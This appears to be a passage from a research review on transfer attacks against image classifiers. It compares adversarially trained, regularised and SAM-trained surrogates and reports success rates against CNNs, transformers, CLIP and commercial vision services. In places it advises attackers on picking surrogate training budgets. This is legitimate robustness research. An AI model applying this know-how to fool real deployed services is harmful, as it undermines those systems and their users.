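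Much of this difference comes from measuring the budget in the L2 norm, since the same change to every value gives a norm seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, the best budgets come to:

- ImageNet, 0.1: 0.1 / √150,528 × 255 = 0.066 grey levels per value
- CIFAR-10, 0.03: 0.03 / √3,072 × 255 = 0.14 grey levels per value
- CIFAR-10, 0.05: 0.05 / √3,072 × 255 = 0.23 grey levels per value

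The CIFAR-10 optimum is a smaller number than the ImageNet optimum, but about two to three and a half times as large per value. The per-value difference may not be real, because the tested budgets are far apart. If the curves have a single peak, the optimum could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 on ImageNet (0.03 to 0.16 grey levels per value) and from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 (0.05 to 0.46 grey levels per value). The per-value ranges overlap, so the best perturbation per value may be the same on both datasets.

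Besides having smaller images, CIFAR-10 has 10 classes instead of 1,000, and Springer and colleagues made most of their CIFAR-10 targets by fine-tuning networks that others had pretrained on larger datasets. Shared pretraining could make the targets more alike, which might explain why even the ordinary surrogate has high cosines with most of them.

On CIFAR-10, transfer to ViT and CLIP peaks at a budget of 0.03, which is no larger than the best budget for the convolutional targets. At large budgets, transfer to ViT falls more than transfer to any other target. The architecture alone therefore evidently doesn't explain why a more robust surrogate works better against transformers on ImageNet. The results also don't fit well with the idea that targets unlike the surrogate need larger budgets, since ViT has by far the lowest cosine with the ordinary surrogate.

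### Attack budget

Zhang and colleagues tested a range of training budgets at attack budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and found that the best training budget varied with the attack budget.

The main comparison shows how the benefit of a slightly robust surrogate changes with the attack budget. For each dataset, it compares an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one whose clean accuracy is within a point. In untargeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, the adversarially trained surrogate trails the ordinary one by 5.4 points at 4/255, by 0.8 at 8/255 and not at all at 16/255.

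Untargeted success is close to 100% at the largest attack budget, which hides further gains, so targeted attacks give a clearer view. The table shows how many percentage points the adversarially trained surrogate adds to targeted success:

| Dataset and target | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | +6.6 | +21.3 | +21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | +5.9 | +19.7 | +21.1 |
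| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | +1.5 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | −2.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 |
| ImageNette, VGG-16 | 0.0 | +12.1 | +51.1 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 | −0.1 | +19.7 | +33.8 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | +0.5 | +22.0 | +68.8 |
| ImageNette, Xception | +0.6 | +19.4 | +69.6 |

On ImageNette, using the adversarially trained surrogate instead of the ordinary one barely raises the success rate of targeted attacks at a perturbation size of 4/255, but raises it by 34 to 70 percentage points at 16/255. The gain at 4/255 is small partly because attacks of that size rarely succeed from either surrogate. Against VGG-16, for example, both succeed on 2.1% of images. At 16/255, the gain is smallest against DenseNet-121, where the ordinary surrogate already succeeds on 60.3% of images.

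The loss on DenseNet-121 may be specific to plain projected gradient descent. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, the adversarially trained surrogate did slightly better than the ordinary one even at 4/255 (61.0% against 58.6%). However, results differed between training runs by more than that gap.

These comparisons involve one adversarially trained surrogate per dataset, so they show that a little robustness becomes more useful as the attack grows, but not where the peak goes. Tests on commercial image-recognition services come closer, because they include two training budgets. Zhang and colleagues sent the services examples crafted on ImageNette surrogates, and the untargeted success rates in percent were:

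| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | 8/255 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| AWS Rekognition | 16/255 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu Cloud | 8/255 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Baidu Cloud | 16/255 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8/255 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 16/255 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The surrogate with a training budget of 1 is best in every row, though its lead on AWS at 8/255 is negligible. The surrogate with a training budget of 5 is worse than the ordinary one on all three services at 8/255, but better on two at 16/255. The targeted results follow the same pattern. With a larger attack budget, a surrogate can therefore at least be more robust before it does worse than the ordinary one, and the best training budget is probably larger too. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest adapting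 the surrogate to the attack budget.

In their 2021 sweep, Springer and colleagues tested four attack budgets, from 8/255 to 24/255, and named about 0.1 as the best training budget for convolutional targets without distinguishing between the attack budgets. Some researchers now use an attack budget of 4/255, for which the best training budget for the same targets is probably smaller.

### Surrogate architecture and training objective

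All these comparisons use residual networks trained as classifiers. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* instead varies the training budget for autoencoders, each trained on no more than 20 images. One version learns to restore rotated images, and another learns to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order. A third, called prototypical, uses class labels and learns to turn each image into a chosen example of its class.

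The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, averaged over seven convolutional ImageNet classifiers, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The first results column is for an earlier method without the adversarial step. The attack budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255.

| Training task | Earlier method, no adversarial step | Training budget 2/255 | Training budget 4/255 | Training budget 8/255 |
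|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 43.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Shuffled pieces | 43.7 | 24.8 | 27.8 | 35.9 |
| Prototypical | 29.3 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 24.0 |

The first two versions are best at 2/255 and much worse at 8/255. The prototypical version is best at 4/255, but only by half a point, and is only slightly worse at 8/255. The training objective therefore affects at least how much a large budget hurts performance. The study tested no budgets between zero and 2/255, so the best budget for the first two versions could be lower than 2/255.

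A budget of 2/255 is small for these autoencoders but would be large for a classifier. It lets every value change by 2 grey levels. For an ImageNet input, that is equivalent to an L2 budget of about 3, which is about thirty times a budget of 0.1 and makes a classifier strongly robust. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the autoencoders were trained against a single-step attack, which is weaker than the usual multi-step one. Still, the budget that counts as "slightly robust" depends on the kind of surrogate.

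The paper's explanation for the decline is also specific to its attack, which makes the autoencoder reconstruct images badly. As the training budget grows, the loss surface around clean images becomes smoother, until the attacker has trouble raising the reconstruction error at all. The decline here may have more to do with the attack failing on the surrogate than with lost features or diverging gradients.

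A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparable sweep of training budgets on transformer or CLIP-type surrogates. Awad and colleagues trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures, but they used the same adversarial training protocol for all of them, so their results can't show which budget is best. It is therefore unknown whether the best budget for a transformer surrogate is near 0.1.

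### Choosing a budget for an unknown target

Springer and colleagues advise an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture to balance the best training budget for convolutional targets against the best one for transformers. Judging by their cosines, this compromise seems to lose little of the benefit. With a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet, a budget of 0.25 or 0.5 gives about nine-tenths of the largest improvement over ordinary training for both groups. A budget of 0.1 gives 84% of it for the transformers, and a budget of 1 gives 69% for the convolutional networks.

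At higher training budgets, targeted success with the logit loss falls faster than the cosines do, and by a budget of 1 it has lost half its gain on convolutional targets. This favours 0.25 over 0.5 if the target is likely to be convolutional or the attack budget is below 16/255. A training budget of 0.5 suits cross-entropy attacks better. For smaller images, it makes sense to reduce the training budget in proportion to image width. On CIFAR-10 this gives 0.04 to 0.07, close to where the cosines peak.

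*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, used a ResNet-50 with a much lower training budget of 0.01 and found that it improved transfer in most cases. In Springer and colleagues' test, that budget gave just under a third of the largest improvement in cosine for convolutional targets. It is a safe choice but probably misses much of the benefit.

Such a compromise is unlikely to work well if the target might be strongly robust, because success against those targets keeps rising with the surrogate's training budget. An attacker can hedge by crafting each example on two surrogates at once. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* does this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. In targeted attacks with this pair, its method fooled VGG-16 on 71.5% of images and DenseNet-201 on 91.1%. With a vision transformer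 in place of the adversarially trained surrogate, the rates were 56.2% and 72.5%. Both targets are ordinary networks, so an attacker can include a robust surrogate and still succeed against ordinary targets.

Published robustness scores do not help much in choosing among heavily defended surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between this accuracy and transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance, so the study rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

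An evaluator measuring a model's vulnerability has an easier task than an attacker, because they can try several surrogates and keep the highest success rate. The ImageNet surrogates are public, so an evaluator can run the same attack from training budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 3 without any new training. Using only one surrogate can greatly understate the vulnerability. With the logit loss, targeted attacks on CLIP succeeded 0.4% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50, but 26.7% of the time from a surrogate with a training budget of 1.

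## Whether strongly robust models transfer well too

Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks on ordinary convolutional networks succeed less often once the surrogate's training budget passes about 0.1. Two other groups reached conclusions that seem inconsistent with a peak near that budget. Awad and colleagues argued in December 2025 that adversarially trained models are better surrogates in general, because they rely on meaningful features that other models share. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found that adversarial training of the surrogate hardly matters when the target is a commercial service. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used surrogates of very different robustness and allowed very different perturbations.

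### Four architectures, each trained both ways

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and chose four small ones as surrogates, three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For each surrogate, they crafted adversarial examples on the adversarially trained version and on an ordinary version with public weights. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. All attacks were untargeted and used 2,000 images and a budget of 16/255.

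The attack, momentum integrated gradients, computes the gradient at 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. It averages these gradients at each position and multiplies the average by the colour value there. It then adds the result to a running sum from earlier steps and shifts each colour value according to the sign of its sum. In tests by Awad and colleagues, its adversarial examples transferred between convolutional networks and transformers better than those from plain projected gradient descent.

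The table shows the targets' accuracy (%) under attack, averaged over the eight targets of each kind. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary targets, adversarially trained surrogate | Adversarially trained targets, ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained targets, adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
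| DenseNet121 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 11.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 21.7 |
| Mean | 32.88 | 26.58 | 48.09 | 13.16 |

For all four architectures, the adversarially trained version is the better surrogate on average. It does better in 27 of the 32 comparisons on ordinary targets and in all 32 on adversarially trained targets. Springer and colleagues had tested only residual networks as surrogates, so these results are good evidence that adversarial training also improves surrogates from other architecture families.

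On ordinary targets, however, the surrogate's architecture matters more than its training. Adversarially training the surrogate lowers the targets' accuracy by a further 6 points on average, while the choice among ordinary surrogates changes it by up to 17 points. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 is a better surrogate than the adversarially trained versions of the other three architectures.

Part of the 6 points may also come from other differences in training. The ordinary networks were public models with their own training recipes, while Awad and colleagues trained their convolutional networks without extra data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues found that strong augmentation makes a surrogate worse, so leaving it out could have helped.

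The averages include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway. This affects comparisons between the two kinds of target, but not between surrogates on the same targets. Without an attack, the ordinary targets average 78.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%. The adversarially trained surrogates lower these accuracies by 51.7 and 51.2 points respectively. Awad and colleagues stress that robust models are especially good at attacking each other. This still holds when the drop is measured as a share of the images that the targets could classify (80% for adversarially trained targets against 66% for ordinary ones), but the gap is smaller than it looks from the figures of 13.16% and 26.58%.

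### Attribution maps

Awad and colleagues explain their results with attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a network's answer. They computed the maps with integrated gradients, which their attack also uses. In a photograph of an ostrich, the map for the adversarially trained DenseNet121 highlights the head, body and legs, while the map for the ordinary version highlights feather texture and patches of background.

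They infer that attacking the robust version disrupts parts of the image that many networks use, while attacking the ordinary version disrupts details used mainly by that network. This is similar to Springer and colleagues' shared-features explanation.

The exceptions fit this account fairly well. In four of the five comparisons that the ordinary surrogate wins, the surrogate and target have related architectures. For example, DenseNet121 attacks DenseNet201, and EfficientNet-B0 attacks MobileNetV3, which shares parts of its design. Related networks presumably learn many of the same details, so an attack on those details can still transfer. The fifth win, DenseNet121 against EfficientNet-B7, is by little more than a point and could be chance. Awad and colleagues report that the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 spreads its attributions more widely than most ordinary networks, which would help explain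 why it is such a good surrogate.

But the maps are a few examples judged by eye. A stronger test would measure how widely each surrogate's attributions spread and check whether this predicts transfer across all the architectures. The maps also can't separate the effect of shared features from that of smoothness, since adversarial training changes both.

### How robust these surrogates were

All the adversarially trained networks in the study had a training budget of 2/255 per colour value, half the L∞ budget usual for defence on ImageNet. Changing every colour value in an ImageNet image by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 3.0, which isn't small compared with the budgets in the 2021 study.

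This conversion gives an upper bound. Every perturbation within the 2/255 limit also fits within an L2 budget of 3.04, but the L2 budget allows many others, including large changes to a few important pixels. Training with an L2 budget of 3 is therefore harder, and the L2 equivalent of 2/255 is probably somewhat lower.

Clean accuracy gives a rough indication of robustness here. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Awad and colleagues scores 60.6% on clean images, slightly less than the 62.8% of the one that Springer and colleagues borrowed, which was trained with an L2 budget of 3. Awad and colleagues used a different training method, which saves compute by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. Even so, their surrogates seem to be far more robust than the ones that worked best on ordinary convolutional targets in 2021.

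The strongly robust surrogates may have been trained well past the budget at which transfer peaks and still have transferred better than ordinary surrogates. In the representation-transfer test, a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3 overlapped with convolutional targets barely more than the ordinary surrogate did, so a modest gain on ordinary targets is roughly what we would expect. Slightly robust versions of the same surrogates might have transferred even better.

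### Large and small attack budgets

Wang and colleagues reported the most striking result in favour of strongly robust surrogates in July 2026. They used plain projected gradient descent with 10 steps and an attack budget of 16/255, and counted only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. On average, examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary architectures on 6.2% of images, while examples crafted on a robust Swin-B, a vision transformer, fooled four ordinary targets on 78.5%.

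The robust classifiers come from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* gives its ImageNet test budget as 4/255. Developers often train with the budget they expect in the test, so these models are probably strongly robust, though their training budgets may have differed from the test budget.

The gap between 6.2% and 78.5% overstates the effect of robustness because the two surrogates also have different architectures, and the study has no ordinary Swin-B surrogate for comparison. Architecture can make a large difference. In the study's results for another attack, changing the ordinary surrogate from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, raised success on the ordinary ViT-B from 65.0% to 92.8% without adversarial training. The 78.5% average also includes the ordinary Swin-B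 as a target, which the robust Swin-B fooled on 95.6% of images. Excluding this target, which shares the surrogate's architecture, lowers the average to 72.8%.

At an attack budget of 4/255, however, examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images, even though the two share an architecture. Six attacks designed to transfer had success rates between 1.4% and 6.4%.

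One reason is that an attack of this size often fails on the robust surrogate itself. Plain projected gradient descent fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images at 4/255 and on 88.2% at 16/255. This can't be the full reason, though, because at most about one in six of the examples that fooled the surrogate also transferred.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* allows a broader comparison at small attack budgets, because it ran nine attacks from ordinary surrogates and from the least robust, median and most robust models in a collection of defended networks. The table shows its results for the most robust surrogate beside those of the other two studies. Each figure is how many percentage points untargeted attacks took off the accuracy of ordinary targets.

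| Study and dataset | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 6.2 | 78.5 |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 | 22.2 |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.2 | 7.8 |

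The robust surrogates do better in both studies that allow 16/255 and much worse at the smaller budgets. The attacks, surrogates and images also differ between rows, so the attack budget may not explain the full reversal. But Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change against commercial services when they increased only the attack budget.

LGV behaves differently from the other eight attacks. Before crafting any examples, it continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, without adversarial training. With LGV, the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate removed 89.5 points from ordinary targets, while no other attack from that surrogate removed more than 27. According to the study, this is because the extra training makes the surrogate less robust. If so, a little ordinary training can turn a strongly robust model into a good surrogate for small attacks by reducing the robustness that limited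 its transfer.

Against robust targets, robust surrogates keep their advantage over ordinary ones. In tests by Awad and colleagues, attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 16.2 points, compared with 51.2 for attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. In tests by Wang and colleagues at 4/255, plain projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled its robust counterpart on 0.4% of images, while attacks between robust classifiers succeeded on 5.8%. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 4.6 points, while the best from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates can therefore make a defended model look much safer than it is.

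### Distortion as a confounder

Wang and colleagues worry that a perturbation of 16/255 may simply spoil the image, and this concern applies to the large untargeted gains above. They tested how much stricter conditions matter, using seven attacks with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In untargeted attacks, the strongest method fooled other ordinary architectures on 71.9% of images at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. In targeted attacks at 16/255, it fooled them on 11.7%. It still fooled its own surrogate more than 96% of the time under both stricter conditions.

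These drops are consistent with distortion but don't prove it. A smaller perturbation also moves the input less far in any direction the models share, and targeted attacks are harder to transfer even between models with a lot in common.

Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed every colour value at random by either plus or minus 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25/255. They drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times, and never used a gradient. The services then misclassified a substantial share of the images:

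| Service | Misclassified with random patterns (%) | Average over the gradient attacks in the main regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 39.1 | 23.2 |
| Baidu Cloud | 36.7 | 19.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| AWS Rekognition | 16.5 | 7.1 |

The averages are easy to beat because they include attacks that keep the perturbation as small as possible. Still, random noise of this size evidently causes many errors without exploiting anything specific to the surrogate. Mao and colleagues also found that the misclassification rate correlated much more closely with a perturbation's L2 norm (above 0.8) than with its L∞ norm (at most 0.41). Two surrogates with the same attack budget of 16/255 could therefore have different success rates simply because one yields perturbations with a larger L2 norm.

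However, perturbation size alone can't explain how well the robust Swin-B's examples transfer. The ordinary ResNet-50's examples came from the same attack with the same L∞ limit of 16/255, yet they fooled other models on only 6.2% of images, so the pattern of the perturbation must matter too.

The pattern could still succeed by damaging the image. Perturbations from robust models tend to follow objects, and one that wipes out a dog's head could make any classifier fail, even one that shares no particular weakness with the surrogate. Awad and colleagues would call this an attack on shared meaningful features. An untargeted success fits both descriptions, but a targeted success can help distinguish them.

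The targeted evidence is less favourable to strongly robust surrogates. With an attack budget of 16/255, Zhang and colleagues measured these targeted success rates (%) on commercial services:

| Service | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | 23.8 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| Baidu Cloud | 16.6 | 27.6 | 17.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 15.6 | 24.9 | 16.5 |

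The surrogate with a training budget of 5 is no better than the ordinary one on two of the services and slightly better on AWS, while the less robust surrogate is clearly better on all three. This agrees with the drop that Springer and colleagues found in the success of targeted attacks when robustness increases past the peak, and distortion can't easily explain it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues report targeted attacks from robust classifiers on ordinary ones, so their large untargeted gains don't contradict the drop.

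### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues also compared the models without relying on attack success. For each colour value in an image, they recorded whether increasing it would raise the model's loss (+1), lower it (−1) or barely change it (0, for gradients with magnitude below 0.00001). They call this an adversarial sensitivity map, and they measure how similar two models are by the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. Unlike the ordinary gradient cosine, this measure gives every sensitive position the same weight and ignores the rest.

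Pairs of robust classifiers had clearly positive similarity, even when their architectures differed. Similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and robust ones. The robust classifiers' maps concentrated on the object in the photograph, while the ordinary classifiers' maps looked like scattered noise. Transfer at 4/255, adjusted for how easy each target was to fool directly, followed the same pattern and was strongest between robust classifiers.

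The maps therefore support the claim that robust models share weaknesses with one another, but not the broader claim that they share them with ordinary models. If anything, the maps make the robust Swin-B's success harder to explain, because its examples fooled ordinary targets whose maps have almost nothing in common with those of robust classifiers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap is one-way. A robust model is sensitive in a small region around the object, and an ordinary model is sensitive in many places, including that region. A perturbation crafted on the robust model can therefore affect the ordinary one, but one crafted on the ordinary model mostly falls where the robust model doesn't respond. Springer and colleagues found a similar one-way overlap in February 2021. But the sensitivity map also records direction, and a near-zero cosine means that the two models often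 disagree about direction where both are sensitive, or are seldom sensitive in the same places. The suggestion explains why robust surrogates transfer to ordinary targets better than ordinary surrogates transfer to robust targets, but not why robust surrogates would reach a success rate above 70%.

The maps describe the loss only at the original image, so a larger perturbation may reach directions they don't show. This is consistent with tests on systems that answer questions about images and differed only in their image encoder. Examples crafted on three robust encoders fooled the system with the ordinary CLIP encoder on 0.8% to 2.4% of images at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but on 28.2% to 31.0% at 16/255. An attack on the CLIP system itself succeeded on 39.6% at 16/255.

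### The commercial services study

Mao and colleagues made the broadest case that a surrogate's robustness matters little. They attacked four commercial services with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, using 200 original images for object recognition and 200 for classifying the gender of faces. Their main analysis covers ResNets of three depths, with and without pretraining, each trained on plain, augmented or adversarial data. For every combination, they measured how often the service made a mistake, then used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed.

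For objects, adversarial training raised the misclassification rate by an estimated 1.0 percentage point, barely distinguishable from zero. For gender, it lowered the services' misclassification rate by 2.1 points for women and 1.6 points for men. Both falls are statistically significant, and they are not small given average rates of only about 6% and 7%. Mao and colleagues concluded that training a good surrogate takes trial and error and depends heavily on the task.

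This study usefully tested real services, whose architecture and training data the attacker doesn't know, but its treatment of adversarial training is much weaker. It treated it as a yes-or-no factor, so the regression can't show how the effect changes with the budget. For the pretrained object classifiers, Mao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so adversarial training could hardly have changed the features. These surrogates make up half of the object group, and the other half were trained on only about 4,000 photographs. The results also average over attacks whose perturbations are too small to transfer well from any surrogate, which would make a real difference between surrogates look smaller.

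Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They used the same code on three of the four services, and the surrogate's training budget made a clear difference. Adversarial training also measurably changed the smoothness and gradients of their surrogates. Their experiment is the better test of adversarial training, though it covers only two budgets and only object recognition. It doesn't explain the negative result for gender, where Mao and colleagues did retrain the whole network.

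### Whether a peak could hide in a near-zero correlation

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a rise followed by a fall. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attacks at 16/255, for example, average success over the three services was 39.8% for the ordinary surrogate, 55.7% at a training budget of 1 and 43.1% at a budget of 5. The correlation between training budget and success across these three surrogates is only −0.13, even though success was 16 percentage points higher at a budget of 1 than for the ordinary surrogate.

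The ten surrogates of Springer and colleagues show the same thing more clearly. In the representation-transfer test, their average cosine with convolutional targets rises as the training budget grows, then falls below where it started. The rank correlation between the budget and this cosine is therefore close to zero (−0.03), even though the budget does make a difference.

Comparing surrogates only with and without adversarial training can similarly miss the peak. If the adversarially trained surrogates lie beyond the peak, where success has fallen back to about its level without adversarial training, the training will seem to have no effect. This could have happened in Mao and colleagues' experiments, but the frozen layers are enough to explain much of their result for objects.

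This explanation is less likely to account for the ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, which showed no consistent link between robustness and transfer. The targets there were other defended models, and Springer and colleagues found that transfer to defended models did not fall when the surrogate was trained with a large budget. The ranking also can't show the usual peak at slight robustness, because it scores models by their accuracy under an 8/255 attack. A slightly robust CIFAR-10 model would score close to zero, as the 1/255 network of Aggarwal and colleagues did, and so would an ordinary model.

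A simpler explanation is that the test was too small. With ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also differ in architecture and training method, and Awad and colleagues' results show that architecture alone can greatly change transfer. In the study's other experiment, transfer seems to improve with surrogate robustness and then level off. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points with ordinary surrogates, 7.2 with the least robust defended surrogate, 9.0 with the median one and 8.3 with the most robust. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 1.7, 3.4, 4.2 and 4.4. Against these targets, using a defended surrogate seems to matter more than using the most robust one, but each figure for a defended surrogate comes from a single model.

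## Whether other training methods give the same gain

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing adversarially trained surrogates with ordinary ones. These comparisons can't show whether the adversarial examples used in training matter in themselves or only make the surrogate's loss smoother. If only smoothness matters, an attacker should get the same gain from any method that smooths the loss equally, even one that never perturbs an image. Zhang and colleagues compared slight adversarial training with several such methods.

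### Penalising gradients and sharp minima

Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss, so that training minimises

E[ ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖ ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = r, this should have nearly the same effect as adversarial training with a small L2 budget r. The match probably fails at larger strengths. With λ = 0.5, a ResNet-18 kept 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network that Springer and colleagues trained with an L2 budget of 0.5 kept 86.5%, although other training settings differed too.

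Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradients of the class scores z instead:

E[ ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓz(x)‖ ]

Here ∇ₓz is a matrix with one row per class, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If small changes to the image barely move any class score, they barely move the loss either, so this penalty should also make the surrogate smoother. It differs most from input-gradient regularisation on images that the network classifies with near certainty. The loss gradient is close to zero there, so that method has little effect, but the class scores can still have large gradients for the Jacobian penalty to reduce.

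Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, changes the weights and leaves the image alone. It looks for weights θ whose loss L stays low even after the worst small change v to them:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v)

Each SAM update computes the gradient at θ + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, a step of length ρ uphill from the current weights θ, and then applies that gradient to θ. This should smooth the loss with respect to the image only indirectly. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a small change to either can have the same effect on its output. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak indirect effect. Both input penalties made the loss much smoother than SAM did, particularly on CIFAR-10.

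None of these methods directly optimizes gradient similarity, since the attacker doesn't know the target, but SAM still increases it. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a SAM-trained network behaves like an average over many networks, so that attacking it resembles attacking an ensemble.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The table compares ResNet-18 surrogates when plain untargeted projected gradient descent is used to attack an ordinary VGG-16. The cosine is the average similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the target's.

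| Training of the surrogate | Clean accuracy (%) | Cosine with target | Success at 4/255 (%) | Success at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| Slight adversarial training | 94.3 | 0.139 | 50.3 | 82.7 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 92.8 | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.5 | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
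| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 92.7 | 0.153 | 58.2 | 95.5 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 95.2 | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 |

The cosine for slight adversarial training is for a training budget of 0.01, which may not be the budget behind its success rates.

Every alternative beats slight adversarial training in this comparison, so adversarial training is not necessary for a better surrogate. Input-gradient regularisation is the most informative case because it raises attack success at 8/255 by 22 percentage points while barely changing the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients at clean images. As the smoothness explanation predicts, a surrogate can therefore improve a great deal without its gradients becoming more like the target's.

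SAM reaches about the same success rate with less smoothing and a higher cosine similarity. At an attack budget of 4/255, SAM and Jacobian regularisation have success rates about 10 points higher than input-gradient regularisation, but at 8/255 all three are within 3 points. This fits the idea that similarity matters most for small perturbations and smoothness matters more as the perturbation grows. The surrogate trained with both SAM and the Jacobian penalty has the highest cosine similarity and the highest success rate at both budgets.

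The surrogates shared an architecture, a training length and an attack, but the methods may not have been equally strong. Zhang and colleagues limited the penalties only enough to keep clean accuracy above 90%. Input-gradient regularisation lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and slight adversarial training by only 0.1, so a larger training budget might have closed some of the gap between them. But this can't explain the whole result, because SAM and Jacobian regularisation did not lower accuracy and still did much better.

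### The reversal on ImageNette

The ResNet-50 surrogates for ImageNette had these untargeted success rates (%) against an ordinary MobileNetV2:

| Training of the surrogate | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| Slight adversarial training | 15.3 | 59.3 | 97.5 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 65.2 | 95.7 |
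| Jacobian regularisation | 21.7 | 67.6 | 94.7 |
| SAM | 12.8 | 42.3 | 81.0 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 24.3 | 78.5 | 98.7 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 28.1 | 73.1 | 96.6 |

SAM now does worse than slight adversarial training and both input penalties. The order of those three is uncertain at 8/255, because the rate for input-gradient regularisation varied by 16 points either way between training runs. SAM's rate varied by only about 1 point.

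At 16/255, slight adversarial training has the highest success rate of any single method. In targeted attacks at that budget, it averages 89% over the four ImageNette targets, level with input-gradient regularisation and ahead of Jacobian regularisation (84%) and SAM (69%). An attacker allowed large perturbations would gain little by switching to another single method.

If smoothness were the only cause, the input penalties should have beaten SAM on both datasets, because they made the surrogates smoother. Yet on CIFAR-10, SAM beat input-gradient regularisation in all 12 targeted comparisons, and on ImageNette, Jacobian regularisation beat SAM in all 24 comparisons, targeted and untargeted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity must also matter. That explains SAM's lead on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't predict that SAM would fall behind on ImageNette.

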